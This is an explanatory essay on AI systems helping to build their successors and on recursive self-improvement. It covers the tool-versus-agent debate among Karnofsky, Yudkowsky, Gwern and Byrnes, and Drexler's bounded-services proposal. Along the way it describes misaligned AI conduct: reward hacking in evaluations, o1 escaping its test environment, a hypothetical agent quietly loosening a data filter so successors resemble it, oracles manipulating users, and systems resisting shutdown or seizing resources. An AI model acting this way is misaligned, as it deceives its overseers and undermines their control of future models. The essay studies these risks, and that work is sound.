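# Building AI with AI help: whether the helping system needs goals of its own, and what recursive self-improvement implies

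## What it means to build AI with AI, and what counts as a goal

AI-assisted development is the use of AI systems to do part of the work of building other AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies that make the most capable ("frontier") models now use their existing models every day to write code, run experiments and grade the answers of models still in training. A system that does such work is a *design assistant*, and the system it helps to build is its *successor*. AI help may make progress much faster. It can also pass the peculiarities of one generation of systems to the next. This raises a question older than any of these companies: does a system that can design better systems need goals of its own, and if it has some, what happens to them in the systems it builds?

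### How a model gets made

A frontier model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers (its weights) and very little on hand-written rules. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a huge and varied body of text. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, this step alone produces sophisticated abilities. Developers then train the model further on tasks and feedback.

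Training runs are part of a larger research process. People decide which idea to try, such as a new network design or a new mix of data. They write the code, collect and clean the data, start the run, watch for crashes and test the resulting model. Managers then decide whether the model is good enough and safe enough to release. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, researchers described their days as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. They reported that implementing hypotheses took longer than thinking of them.

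*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work of building AI between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power. Engineers write and debug code, keep experiments from crashing, build simulated environments and assemble datasets. AI helped mostly with the engineers' work. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, and an employee of a frontier AI company described generating about a thousand practice environments for training future models. These are anecdotes from people inside the industry, and the report also cites a study in which AI tools sometimes slowed programmers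 down.

The help has since reached the scientists' side. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an introduction to the subject on 30 November 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, some projects now have AI systems coming up with ideas and trying them out, while people keep the choice of research priorities and decide which findings deserve more work. Roughly, then, the division of labour has changed like this:

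| Step | Before about 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to try | People | People set priorities; AI systems propose ideas in some projects |
| Writing code | People | AI systems write most new code at several companies |
| Preparing data | People, with conventional software | AI systems filter data and generate practice tasks |
| Training | People start runs and fix faults | AI agents run experiments and repair the infrastructure |
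| Testing | People write tests and grade answers | AI systems grade at scale; people judge which results to pursue |
| Deciding to release | People | People |

(An agent here is a model that can use tools and take many steps without a person in between.)

The middle column oversimplifies. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The amount of code has grown, and Anthropic attributes more than four-fifths of what it published in May 2026 to its model Claude, according to the Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* Progress also varies by job. The same article gives the example of acquiring a collection of undigitised scientific papers, which takes negotiation. People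 may still do that work long after programmers have stopped typing code.

### From ordinary tools to a closed loop

Ways of building AI differ in how much of the work AI does. In human-only development, people write the code, design the experiments and judge the results, using ordinary software. In AI-assisted development, AI design assistants do some of that work while people set the direction. In full recursive self-improvement, each version of a model produces the next, and no one needs to step in.

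Most of the argument is about the wide range of cases in the middle. Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that accelerates AI research. They deliberately don't separate systems that help a researcher from systems that replace one for part of the job, because real workflows mix the two. Some observers see this mixture as the start of a feedback loop, while others see a change more like the switch from paper to spreadsheets, and both groups can agree on everything the models have actually done. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes how 35 Chinese researchers divide self-improving AI into five levels.

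"Recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. The AI Security Institute applies the term to the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) defines it similarly, as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. But *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND paper, uses the term for systems that *contribute* to their own improvement. A model that fixes a bug in the code for training its next version arguably meets the RAND definition but falls far short of the AI Security Institute's.

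Companies divide along the same line. Some count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others count only the fully autonomous kind. Elon Musk's remarks about his company xAI drew on both views. The Los Angeles Times reports that he said in March that "every successive model is built by the one before it", then clarified that people were still involved.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI improves AI and the improved system does the next round. Humans may still do some of the work; the loop is *full* when no human work is needed. The Alignment Forum's *Recursive self-improvement* entry contrasts an agent that improves itself and gets a steady series of gains with one that improves its ability to make improvements, so that each gain enlarges the next. Speeding up a piece of training code once is an improvement, but a turn of the loop means producing a model that is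 better at finding such speed-ups and setting that model to work.

As far as outsiders can tell, no one has met the stricter standard yet. In October 2026 Sarma and colleagues knew of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Such a system could exist undisclosed, since they also found no systematic reporting by the companies on how much of their research AI now does. The AI Security Institute has told the British prime minister that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

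### Where the idea comes from

The classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an intelligence explosion to follow. The argument assumes a machine that beats people at everything, including design. It leaves open what happens when machines beat people at only some of the steps, which is roughly the present situation. The argument also concerns only the machine's ability. Good addressed its disposition in a proviso, reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, that the machine would be the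 last invention people need make so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In an earlier essay, Good (1962) had already noticed that an assistant's own interests might affect its successor. He wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one, and proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

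Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, later coined the term "seed AI". The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this thinking took place, describes an artificial general intelligence that starts out with little ability and improves by repeatedly rewriting its own source code, with no human intervention. The system has a goal, which is supposed to survive the rewriting. An earlier version of the entry, in the revision history on the Alignment Forum, explains why: the system would judge any modification by its current goal, so it would not make one that it predicted would change that goal. The successor therefore inherits the goal because the system designing it makes sure that it does. The Alignment Forum entry on self-improvement predicted that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves than systems designed for the purpose,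 and a neural network has no readable source code of its own to rewrite. Yet today's models are neural networks, and so far they have contributed to their successors from outside, through the code, data and experiments of the company that builds both. The seed AI argument does not establish whether anything like a goal is passed on this way.

### Three things that go by the name of "goal"

People who disagree about whether a design assistant has goals often mean different things by "goal". The request "make this training code faster" is enough to show the difference.

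Suppose a developer gives the job to a simple search program. The program makes a thousand small random changes to the code, times each version on a fixed trial run, keeps the fastest few and repeats the process from those. Speed on the trial run is the *score*, and the timing routine is the *evaluator* (in other setups the evaluator is a model or a person). The program uses the score only to filter versions it has already made. It doesn't predict what a change will do or pick a change for the sake of its consequences.

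Training a model also involves a score. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, an evaluator scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is part of the training process and doesn't have to be computed after training stops. Whether the model itself has come to seek high scores is a separate question.

An AI agent asked to make the code faster reads it, measures where the time goes, and finds that the chips sit idle while data loads. It works out that loading the next batch early would help, makes the change, and checks that the results are still the same. The agent chose this change because it expected it to make the code faster. That makes it a *goal-directed system*, one that chooses its actions by how well it expects them to bring about some outcome. Faster code is its *task goal*, an outcome that somebody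 supplied for one piece of work and that lapses when the work ends. If tomorrow's request is to make the code slower and easier to read, the agent will do that.

Or suppose that in every job the agent favours outcomes in which later models resemble it. While speeding up the code, it finds a filter that removes the kind of text it would write, and it loosens the filter slightly. It does make the code faster, but nobody asked it to change the filter, and it will look for similar opportunities in later jobs. The agent has a *standing aim*, which is an outcome that a system favours across tasks, whether or not anyone asked for it. Standing aims need not be sinister. A developer may well want a model that protects private data whatever else it is doing.

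So "an assistant with no goals of its own" is best read as an assistant with no standing aims. The search program clearly fits that description. The agent fits if its task goals end when the task does, but we can't tell from one job whether they do. An agent whose only goal is to make the code faster may make exactly the same edits as one with a standing aim that faster code happens to serve.

Some bad behaviour, such as *reward hacking*, needs no standing aim. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, if training code is scored on speed, the fastest version might skip half the training examples or return a saved result from an earlier run. A random search will keep that version just as it would a real improvement, because it runs faster. An agent might produce the same version by reading its task goal too literally. A model that had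 acquired a standing aim of scoring well would hack the reward wherever it could.

This general kind of cheating is common in current models. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding it in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. Its cause is less clear. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents the most worrying explanation, drawn from lectures by Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method of training models on human feedback. He holds that present training methods produce models that want high scores, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, getting high scores has become something close to a standing aim for these models. But frequent cheating cannot establish this, because models that pursued a task goal too literally would also cheat often. A model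 that pursued high scores when its task gave it no reason to would be better evidence.

### Five questions to ask of a design assistant

Because "goal" has so many meanings, it is more informative to trace where an assistant's objectives come from and where their effects end up. Five questions cover most of this.

1. Who sets the objective? For the training code it was a developer, in one sentence. In a full loop no person would have to.

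2. What proposes changes? It could be a random process, a language model or a researcher. A proposer that can foresee consequences makes better suggestions than a random one, but foresight is also what a standing aim would need in order to steer them.

3. What judges the changes? Nobody can talk a stopwatch round, but a program can fool it by skipping work. A person may spot the trick and takes much longer. Developers increasingly use a language model as the judge, a technique that Toner and colleagues find in use at massive scale for filtering training data, for safety training and for grading solutions. A model can catch things that a stopwatch misses, though it may also share the blind spots of the model whose work it is marking.

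4. What does the system carry from task to task? The simple search program can start from nothing each time. A language model brings the same weights to every job, and some agents also keep notes or a store of earlier work. A standing aim has to reside somewhere of this kind.

5. What of it can pass into the successor? Developers may copy the weights directly, but there are less obvious routes: code the assistant wrote, data it generated or let through a filter, practice environments it built, and grades it gave that then served as the score in training. The larger the share of the work that AI systems do, the AI Security Institute observes, the more each generation shapes the next. The influence need not start with the assistant, either. Sarma and colleagues warn that an intruder who compromised a company's internal research agent could subtly influence the development of its future systems,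 and in that case the aim that reached the successor would be the intruder's.

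## The proposal to build AI that only gives advice, and the dispute over it

Letting a design assistant recommend but never act might keep it free of standing aims. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) stated this proposal clearly enough to start a dispute that continues today. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the institute where Yudkowsky worked (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). As he understood it, the institute expected an advanced AI to have a utility function, a single measure of how good each outcome is, and to reshape the world to maximise it. The urgent task was then to find a utility function that people could live with. Karnofsky objected that the institute had simply assumed the AI would act.

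### Calculate, then show

His example was Google Maps. The program considers possible routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program gains nothing if the driver follows its route, so it has no reason to trick anyone.

Karnofsky described a *tool* and an *agent* as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed dataset D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including what A would probably cause and which other actions scored well, while an agent executes A. Karnofsky observed that in most existing software, programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, and so can choose which second step to write. He was less confident that intelligence in general divides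 this way, though it seemed intuitively right to him.

Building AI this way would work roughly as follows. A person states what the successor should be good at. The tool searches through possible designs, predicts how each would perform and lists the best. People judge the list and build whatever they choose from it. The tool needs to keep only its code and data between requests, and it contributes nothing to the successor except the design, which people build.

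Karnofsky expected the objection that an AI able to improve itself would have to be an agent. He answered that programmers could put a tool through a self-improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of intelligence, and yields another tool. The tool can also keep learning despite its fixed dataset. When more data would help, it can report what to collect and why, and people can stop reviewing particular kinds of request once those have proved safe. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky thought anyone in such a hurry would also ignore the institute's safety theory, so the remedy was security against reckless developers.

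He didn't claim that a tool would always be right. It might misread a question, score the options badly and rank the wrong one first, but it would have no motive to deceive people about the result.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In an earlier essay that Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky argued that a question-answering AI needs goals to decide how to think, because good answers are a tiny fraction of all possible answers. Karnofsky found this vague and said it did not address the comparison with ordinary software. Yudkowsky's longer reply, also from 2012, is more specific.

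Yudkowsky first objected that the comparison with route planners leaves out the difficulty of finding good options to score. Karnofsky had once sketched his tool as a loop that goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome, scores it and keeps the best. Even for roads, real route planners instead use rules of thumb to decide which routes to examine, and some of the faster methods guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best. Yudkowsky's other example was Rubik's Cube. A proposed solution is easy to score by counting its moves, but after researchers had proved that some position needs at least 20 moves, they took another 15 years to produce a program that could solve every position in 20.

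Asking for the best successor AI requires the same kind of search over a far larger space. Nobody can list all the designs, so the answer depends on which ones the system examines as well as how it scores them. To find designs that humans couldn't, the system would probably have to do original research and write its own programs. Yudkowsky concluded that an adviser and an agent would be much more alike in their internal workings than in their outward behavior.

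Both the search and the final summary need a criterion. Google Maps displays its route using a routine that somebody wrote, but when a plan has thousands of unfamiliar consequences, something has to choose which ones to mention. Yudkowsky tried to state formally what "describe the consequences to the user" would mean, and his answer was roughly to choose the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to reality. But that makes the explanation itself an action, selected for its effect on the user's mind. He borrowed an illustration from an online commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the system answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) makes the general point that systems scored on accuracy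 have an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. If the system is instead scored by how well things turn out, a false statement might score best if believing it led people to do the right thing.

This part of the reply seems weaker against a fixed display, because a program that always prints the ten top designs and their predicted test results doesn't choose words for their effect on the reader. But the reader may not understand the designs, which is Yudkowsky's next point.

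People may be unable to check what the search returns. If someone had asked why Deep Blue, the chess computer, preferred a certain move, the full answer would have been a tree of billions of possible continuations. An AI adviser might name a DNA sequence and predict that the protein it produces will cure cancer, and no biologist could confirm by reasoning alone that the protein folds as predicted. After a dozen such answers, users are trusting the system without being able to verify its advice. They could ask only for plans they can understand, but the system would then again be selecting partly for an effect on people's minds.

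Yudkowsky denied that advice-only AI was the obvious choice, though he never said it was impossible or even a bad idea. He also denied that choosing it would make the institute's work unnecessary, because someone would still have to specify the criterion and work out what the search was really selecting for.

### How an adviser with no aims can mislead

Karnofsky admitted that a tool may rank the wrong option first, and this problem matters more as the list of options grows. A calculation with invented numbers, which is not from the 2012 exchange, shows this.

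Suppose an adviser ranks a million designs for a successor. It gives each design a score S = Q + E, where Q is the design's true quality and E is the adviser's error. Q and E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors are as likely to be negative as positive, so the adviser has no bias for or against any design. It recommends the design with the highest score.

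1. Variances of independent quantities add, so S has variance 1 + 1 = 2 and standard deviation √2, about 1.41.

2. The largest of a million draws from a standard normal distribution is on average about 4.86. The highest score is therefore about 4.86 × 1.41, or 6.9.

3. Q and E have the same distribution, so a high sum is no more evidence for a high Q than for a high E. On average each contributes half, and the winner's true quality is about 3.4.

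The winning design is good, but only half as good as the adviser predicted. The adviser's errors average zero across all million designs, but the winner's error averages 3.4 because choosing the highest score favors designs that the adviser happened to overrate. A wider search finds a better design but also increases the overestimate. With only a hundred designs, the winner would score about 3.5 and have a true quality of about 1.8. Expanding the search to a million designs raises the average overestimate from 1.8 to 3.4.

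A person who reads only the top of this adviser's list will see claims that are systematically too good, even though the adviser has no goal of making a particular design win. If the errors concern safety, the designs at the top will tend to be less safe than they look.

The problem is worse if very large errors are more common than the bell curve allows. Suppose the adviser badly misjudges one design in ten thousand, adding 20 points to its score and nothing to its quality. A million designs will include about a hundred of these, and they will take roughly the first hundred places. The winner now scores about 23.5 but has a true quality of about 1.8, because the adviser has in effect chosen from only a hundred designs. For error distributions with very heavy tails (the Cauchy distribution is the textbook case), the winner is on average hardly better than a design picked at random. If true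 quality has the heavier tail instead, because a few designs are exceptionally good, an extreme score mostly reflects real quality.

Testing helps a lot if people test more than the top-ranked design. Carefully testing that design alone would correct its estimated quality from 6.9 to 3.4 but wouldn't find a better one. If people could measure the true quality of the hundred top-ranked designs in the original example, the best would be about 4.6, close to the 4.9 of the best design in the whole pool. In the version with misjudged features, the same hundred tests would find nothing much above 2.5, but the testers would learn that something was wrong with the scores and could look further down the list.

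This assumes that the test's mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's, which may not be true if a language model is the judge. Developers who use scores to search for better programs have already seen programs exploit weak evaluators. Testing a frontier design at full scale may also require a very expensive training run, so developers often have to judge it by small versions.

### Gwern's argument that agents learn better

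Even a perfectly safe adviser may still lose to its competitors. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that systems free to make choices will be more capable than systems that only answer from the data they have. These choices can concern the system's own computation, training and design as well as the outside world. A neural network can learn which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing. A system can also choose which examples to train on, which new data to request, what size and shape of network to use, and which experiment to run next. Gwern cites work at each of these levels in which treating the choice as a decision to optimise improved the results.

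A system that chooses its own data can need far fewer examples. Suppose it has to find the point on a scale at which a component starts to fail, to within a thousandth of the scale's length. It needs roughly a thousand trials if it tests random points, but only ten if it tests the middle of the remaining range each time, because ten halvings cut the range by a factor of 1,024. Gwern cites a similar theoretical result for a toy problem, in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from on the order of 1/ε to on the order of log(1/ε).

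Real tasks are rarely so tidy, but there too a system often learns very little from most of the data. An image classifier trained on 99 pictures of dogs and one of a cat needs more pictures of cats. Robot arms moving at random may never grip the object, so a record of their movements may contain no successes to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games of Go, then played against itself. In Gwern's account, self-play took it from professional to superhuman level, partly because it reached positions that never occur in human games. Experts avoid the stupidest mistakes, so a system trained only on their play may not learn how to respond to them.

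Gwern admits that systems making these choices are harder to build, may need much more computing power to train and don't always learn from fewer examples. But Gwern claims that they end up better, and that their advantage probably grows as hardware improves and tasks get harder.

"Action" here includes spending more computation on a difficult part of a picture, which doesn't give a network a standing aim. It also includes designing experiments, but even a system that does this may be pursuing only the task goal of answering one question. Gwern gives good reasons to let an adviser choose its data and experiments. Doing so does break Karnofsky's specification, in which the data set D is fixed or grows by approved steps, but it doesn't follow that the adviser must favour certain outcomes once the question is answered.

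The argument is harder to avoid for a design assistant, because its work is choosing data, training settings and network designs. An assistant that advises on its successors but cannot run experiments is like a researcher who may only read. *Tools versus agents* similarly concludes that tools seem very effective for finding a route between towns, while agents seem much more useful for plans that involve research and experiments. It adds that a very capable system might need goals at some point in its development, in which case somebody would have to make sure those goals were gone before using it as a tool.

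Gwern also questions whether Google Maps is a tool at all. Google presumably tests variations on users and keeps those that increase usage. Drivers follow the routes, which changes the traffic, and the program then receives the new traffic data. The whole product acts on the world to increase usage and advertising revenue, even though the route finder only draws lines. The same could happen with an AI that advises on AI design. If a company keeps whichever version gives the advice its engineers accept most often, it is selecting for acceptance, and the engineers may not notice.

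The search itself may also start to resemble an agent. In a footnote, Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which describes software that plans its own search. The plan might begin with acquiring more computers and removing anyone likely to interrupt. In such a case, Bostrom advised building an agent openly, so that the programmers could more easily see which criteria determine what it does.

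*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* revisits the 2012 exchange to assess its forecasts. Karnofsky had said that a tool should be "our default picture" of how very general AI would work. He was partly right, since language models get much of their ability from text prediction, which is closer to his fixed dataset than to Gwern's system choosing its own experiments. But companies then added reinforcement learning and tools, and the resulting agents now help to build their successors. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion site to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, attributes this to users wanting agents, and also claims that training for effectiveness tends to make models more driven whatever their makers intend. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. That is evidence that o1 persisted within a task,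 but it doesn't show that o1 wanted anything after the task was over.

### Giving up self-improvement instead

Karnofsky would take away the system's power to act. Another option is to let it act but forbid it to improve itself. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry on a reference site with much material on AI alignment, describes an AI that people build from algorithms they understand and that does not extensively modify itself. Its advantage might come from computing power, such as a very large cluster of machines. The builders would monitor its processes continuously. They could then set aside many hard problems, such as ensuring that safety features survive when a system rewrites itself.

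According to the entry, developers would give up whatever ability self-improvement might have added, and nobody knows how much that is. If it is a lot, a more reckless project could reach some decisive level of capability first. The entry gives this uncertainty as one reason Yudkowsky's institute did not restrict its attention to such designs.

The system might also improve itself even if its builders intend that it won't. Arbital points out that people cannot rewrite their own brains, but they made calculators because they wanted to do arithmetic better than their brains allow. An AI that would do better by thinking differently might likewise build itself an aid from whatever is available. Preventing this could take constant supervision, and supervisors might still miss some cases.

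In the comments under the entry, one critic doubts that "self-modification" differs in any important way from AI systems designing AI. People already build AI with powerful computational tools, the critic says, and those tools will keep improving until human involvement no longer helps. The critic argues that if developers can control one year's systems, using them to design the next year's adds no significant new difficulty. The critic worries instead that AI might become much better at making AI more capable than at making it controllable, perhaps because a program can measure capability, while judging control requires a person.

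The reply in the same thread is that this unevenness is to be expected. Its example is Eurisko, a program by computer scientist Douglas Lenat that achieved some self-improvement but left every problem of control to Lenat. The critic thought this claim went too far and expected AI to give at least some help with control. One old program can't settle the question, but both sides think the danger is that AI's help with design will outpace its help with control. An adviser that never acts could create that imbalance as easily as an agent could.

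### Byrnes's defence of advice-only AI

In the summer of 2019 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tried to rescue advice-only AI, also known as *oracle* AI. He separated the objection that nobody knows how to build an oracle safely, which he took from Yudkowsky, from Gwern's objection that an oracle would lose to agents even if it were safe. Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, deals only with competition and takes a safe oracle for granted. It offers five replies:

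| Byrnes's reply | Part of the competition problem it meets | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| If an oracle is too weak, people can ask it how to build a stronger one and make the changes themselves | Oracles are less capable | People may not be able to check the changes |
| Some more powerful and less safe design will always tempt somebody, so society must agree to stop somewhere, and might as well stop at oracles | Agents are more profitable | Whoever breaks the agreement still gains |
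| A rogue employee could strip the restraints from a safe agent, whereas turning an oracle into an agent takes more technical work | Cheating is easy | Byrnes was unsure how high the barrier is, or whether there is one |
| Auditors could check a rule that an AI may only put pixels on a screen more easily than a rule that its impact must be low | Agreements are hard to enforce | A person who approves everything on the screen satisfies the rule |
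| The arrangement need only last until better ideas make it obsolete | No agreement lasts for ever | Byrnes himself called this a cop-out |

The first reply is a form of recursive self-improvement with a person in every round. It partly answers Gwern's point about ability, since the oracle can become more capable over time. It doesn't address Yudkowsky's point that people may not understand what they are approving, and each round gives the selection error another chance to enter the successor. The replies about rules and barriers seem stronger, because they would still hold if oracles were somewhat worse than agents. Commenters answered that firms often gain by removing the person. In high-frequency trading, for instance, a human check slows reactions. A company whose automated systems had been profitable for years would probably argue that the next upgrade was no different.

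Byrnes took up the safety objection in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (July 2019), which proposes a system that models the world without representing itself. People would ask it for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer, and then try the cure. They could also ask how scientists might improve "this type of system", and it would answer without identifying the system as itself. Byrnes argued that a system with no notion that its outputs affect anything could not plan to manipulate people through them. One commenter agreed that such an oracle might well avoid the dangers of agency, but said that nobody knew how to build one or how to tell in advance whether a system would lack a self-model. Yoshua Bengio's later proposal for a research system designed to have no goals faces a similar burden of proof.

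Within about two weeks Byrnes had replaced the idea. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* he allowed the system to know about itself and restricted its training instead. Developers would fix the training data and their order in advance, and the system would learn only to predict hidden parts of those data. People would then freeze it and ask about a world without advanced AI, such as how somebody there might design a better solar cell. Byrnes reasoned that each adjustment during training makes the system better at a prediction it has already got wrong, and that none rewards it for making future data easier to predict. He later became less confident in this argument, and a further note says he is no longer excited about the direction. A 2022 note on his defence of oracles says the defence contains errors and doesn't reflect his current thinking.

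His two lines of defence also conflict. Under the rules meant to make the oracle safe, it cannot ask for more data, pose a follow-up question or run a simulation, yet Gwern expects these freedoms to make agents better. Byrnes left open whether a system under such rules could do what people want from advanced AI. A design assistant bound by them could suggest an experiment, but it could not learn from the result until people trained a new version.

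## Drexler's proposal: AI progress through many bounded services

Karnofsky, Gwern and Byrnes argued about whether an advanced AI should advise or act, and mostly assumed it would be one system. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, dropped that assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute between 2016 and 2018. He proposed *comprehensive AI services*, a growing collection of systems that each do one kind of job for a client. One of those jobs is building new services. Together, the services could do anything people want from a general AI, including AI research, but none would need an aim beyond its current task.

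### Improvement without a self

Drexler argues that such a collection would improve recursively. If AI gradually speeds up and automates every human task, it will do the same to the parts of AI research that people still do, since those are human tasks too. Drexler treats the premise as a hypothesis, and anyone who expects AI to surpass people at everything has already accepted it.

Drexler describes AI progress as improvement in the stock of technology. For example, one program might find a better rule for adjusting a network's weights, which developers use to train a program that designs networks. Somebody else then uses those networks in a tool that writes code. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, because the field as a whole improves, but no program in the chain rewrites itself. By 2017 researchers had used reinforcement learning to find both new network designs and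 new rules for adjusting weights. People still had to define the range of designs for the programs to search, and Drexler expected that to continue for some time.

Yudkowsky's seed AI puts the same process inside a single agent. Drexler answers that putting the process inside one agent doesn't simplify it, because the agent would still have to invent training methods, run experiments and test the results. It would also have to become good at AI development before it became dangerously good at much else. At that point its makers could use that ability to speed up their ordinary research, and they could inspect the intermediate steps.

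### What keeps a service bounded

A bounded service has a specified job, a fixed allowance of computing power and data, and a deadline. A task can have a narrow subject and still be unbounded. Drexler recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify converting all available resources into chess-playing machinery. The goal concerns only chess, but it sets no limit on what the machine may use or how long it may take.

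These limits bear on Nick Bostrom's argument that staying in operation and acquiring resources would help an AI achieve almost any final goal. Drexler accepts this for goals that extend into the indefinite future, but an AI translator that has half a second and a fixed share of one machine to translate a sentence gains nothing from acquiring a data centre. Bostrom also holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Drexler points out that, if so, a highly intelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence.

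Drexler doesn't limit what the translator knows. A good one might need to understand law, chemistry and human motives. He expects selection for efficiency to keep the translator using this knowledge only for translation, because optimised components, in his words, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". In an invented example, developers score candidate translators by quality minus half a point for each unit of computation. One candidate reaches a quality of 90 with 10 units and scores 85. Another produces identical translations but uses 4 more units considering how to avoid replacement. It scores 83, so the developers discard it. Stronger selection removes more of this wasted computation.

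That works only if the extra thinking doesn't raise the score. Suppose the second candidate spends its 4 units working out what the evaluator rewards, and gains 5 points of measured quality without translating any better. It now scores 95 − 7 = 88 and wins. A penalty on resource use would remove scheming that doesn't affect the score, but reward hacking can survive if it raises the score by more than the added penalty.

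Drexler also separates the work of developing a system from what the system does. For example, a released translator can be fixed software that does not learn from use.

He argues that this separation makes commercial sense too. A self-driving car that learned only from its own trips would learn slowly. Its maker can instead train a new version on records from the whole fleet and send it to every car. A fleet of a thousand cars gathers in a day what one car would gather in almost three years, and the maker can spread the cost of training over all of them. The maker can also test each version before release, which is much harder to do for a car that keeps changing itself.

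### How the services would build a translator

Drexler describes the parts of a service that develops services, but he doesn't follow one request through all of them. Suppose a group of hospitals wants a system that translates discharge instructions from English into Vietnamese. The parts he describes would handle that request roughly as follows.

1. A dialogue service takes the request and asks about whatever is missing, such as how quickly the hospitals need each translation and whether a nurse will check it. A model that predicts human disapproval adds requirements that nobody thought to mention, for instance that the system must never guess a dose.

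2. A matching service looks for an existing system that does something similar. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as long lists of numbers, arranged so that similar ones lie close together. The nearest match here might be a general English–Vietnamese translator.

3. Design services propose ways to adapt that translator or replace it, while other services collect medical texts in both languages. They all work within the budget for this job.

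4. The development services train several candidates. Separate critics then look for errors, and a critic does well by finding a wrong dose that the others missed.

5. People at the hospitals compare the results and choose a candidate. The developers freeze it and release it, and from then on it turns English text into Vietnamese text.

6. Monitoring services gather corrections from all the hospitals. The development services use these to build and test the next version, which replaces the old one.

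Developers can build a translation system without writing a formal definition of translation. Drexler says that in real systems, the training texts, scores and resource limits define the task implicitly. This partly answers Yudkowsky's point that somebody must specify the criterion, although any mistake in the texts or scores becomes part of the definition.

The hospitals set the objective, the design services propose changes, and critics and people judge them. The released translator carries nothing from one document to the next, but the development side keeps a library of earlier designs, data and trained components, and whatever it reuses passes into the successor. A fault in a widely used component could therefore appear in many later systems even if none of them has an aim.

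If the client asks for a better network designer instead of a translator, the same steps complete one cycle of recursive improvement. Drexler thought people could set the direction of this basic research and monitor its results without taking part in the inner steps, where they would cause delays. He reasoned that a new training algorithm affects the world only once somebody builds an application with it. But the people overseeing that application would then have to catch faults from research that nobody had followed closely.

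### Whether high capability implies goals

This proposal would be futile if a capable enough system acquired far-reaching goals whatever its makers intended. One argument that it would do so starts with the need for consistent preferences. A design assistant might prefer design A to B, B to C, and C to A, and be willing to pay a cent to exchange any design for one it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay a cent for C, another for B, and a third to get A back. A trader could repeat this until the assistant ran out of money. An assistant with a consistent ranking can't lose money this way.

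In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a more general result that also covers gambles. If an agent's choices meet a few consistency conditions, there is a utility function u that assigns a number to each outcome o, and the agent chooses as if to maximise the expected value of u. This expected value is the sum of p(o) × u(o) over all outcomes, where p(o) is the probability of o given the action. Yudkowsky and others have used such *coherence theorems* to argue that very capable systems will look like expected-utility maximisers, since they won't leave themselves open to exploitation. Many such maximisers would seek resources and resist being switched off.

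Drexler replies that a system can meet the conditions trivially by never acting, by valuing all outcomes equally, or by acting only once, since it then has no opportunity to be inconsistent. A translation system that always gives the same translation for the same text can use any amount of knowledge and still meet the conditions, without having any preference about what happens afterwards.

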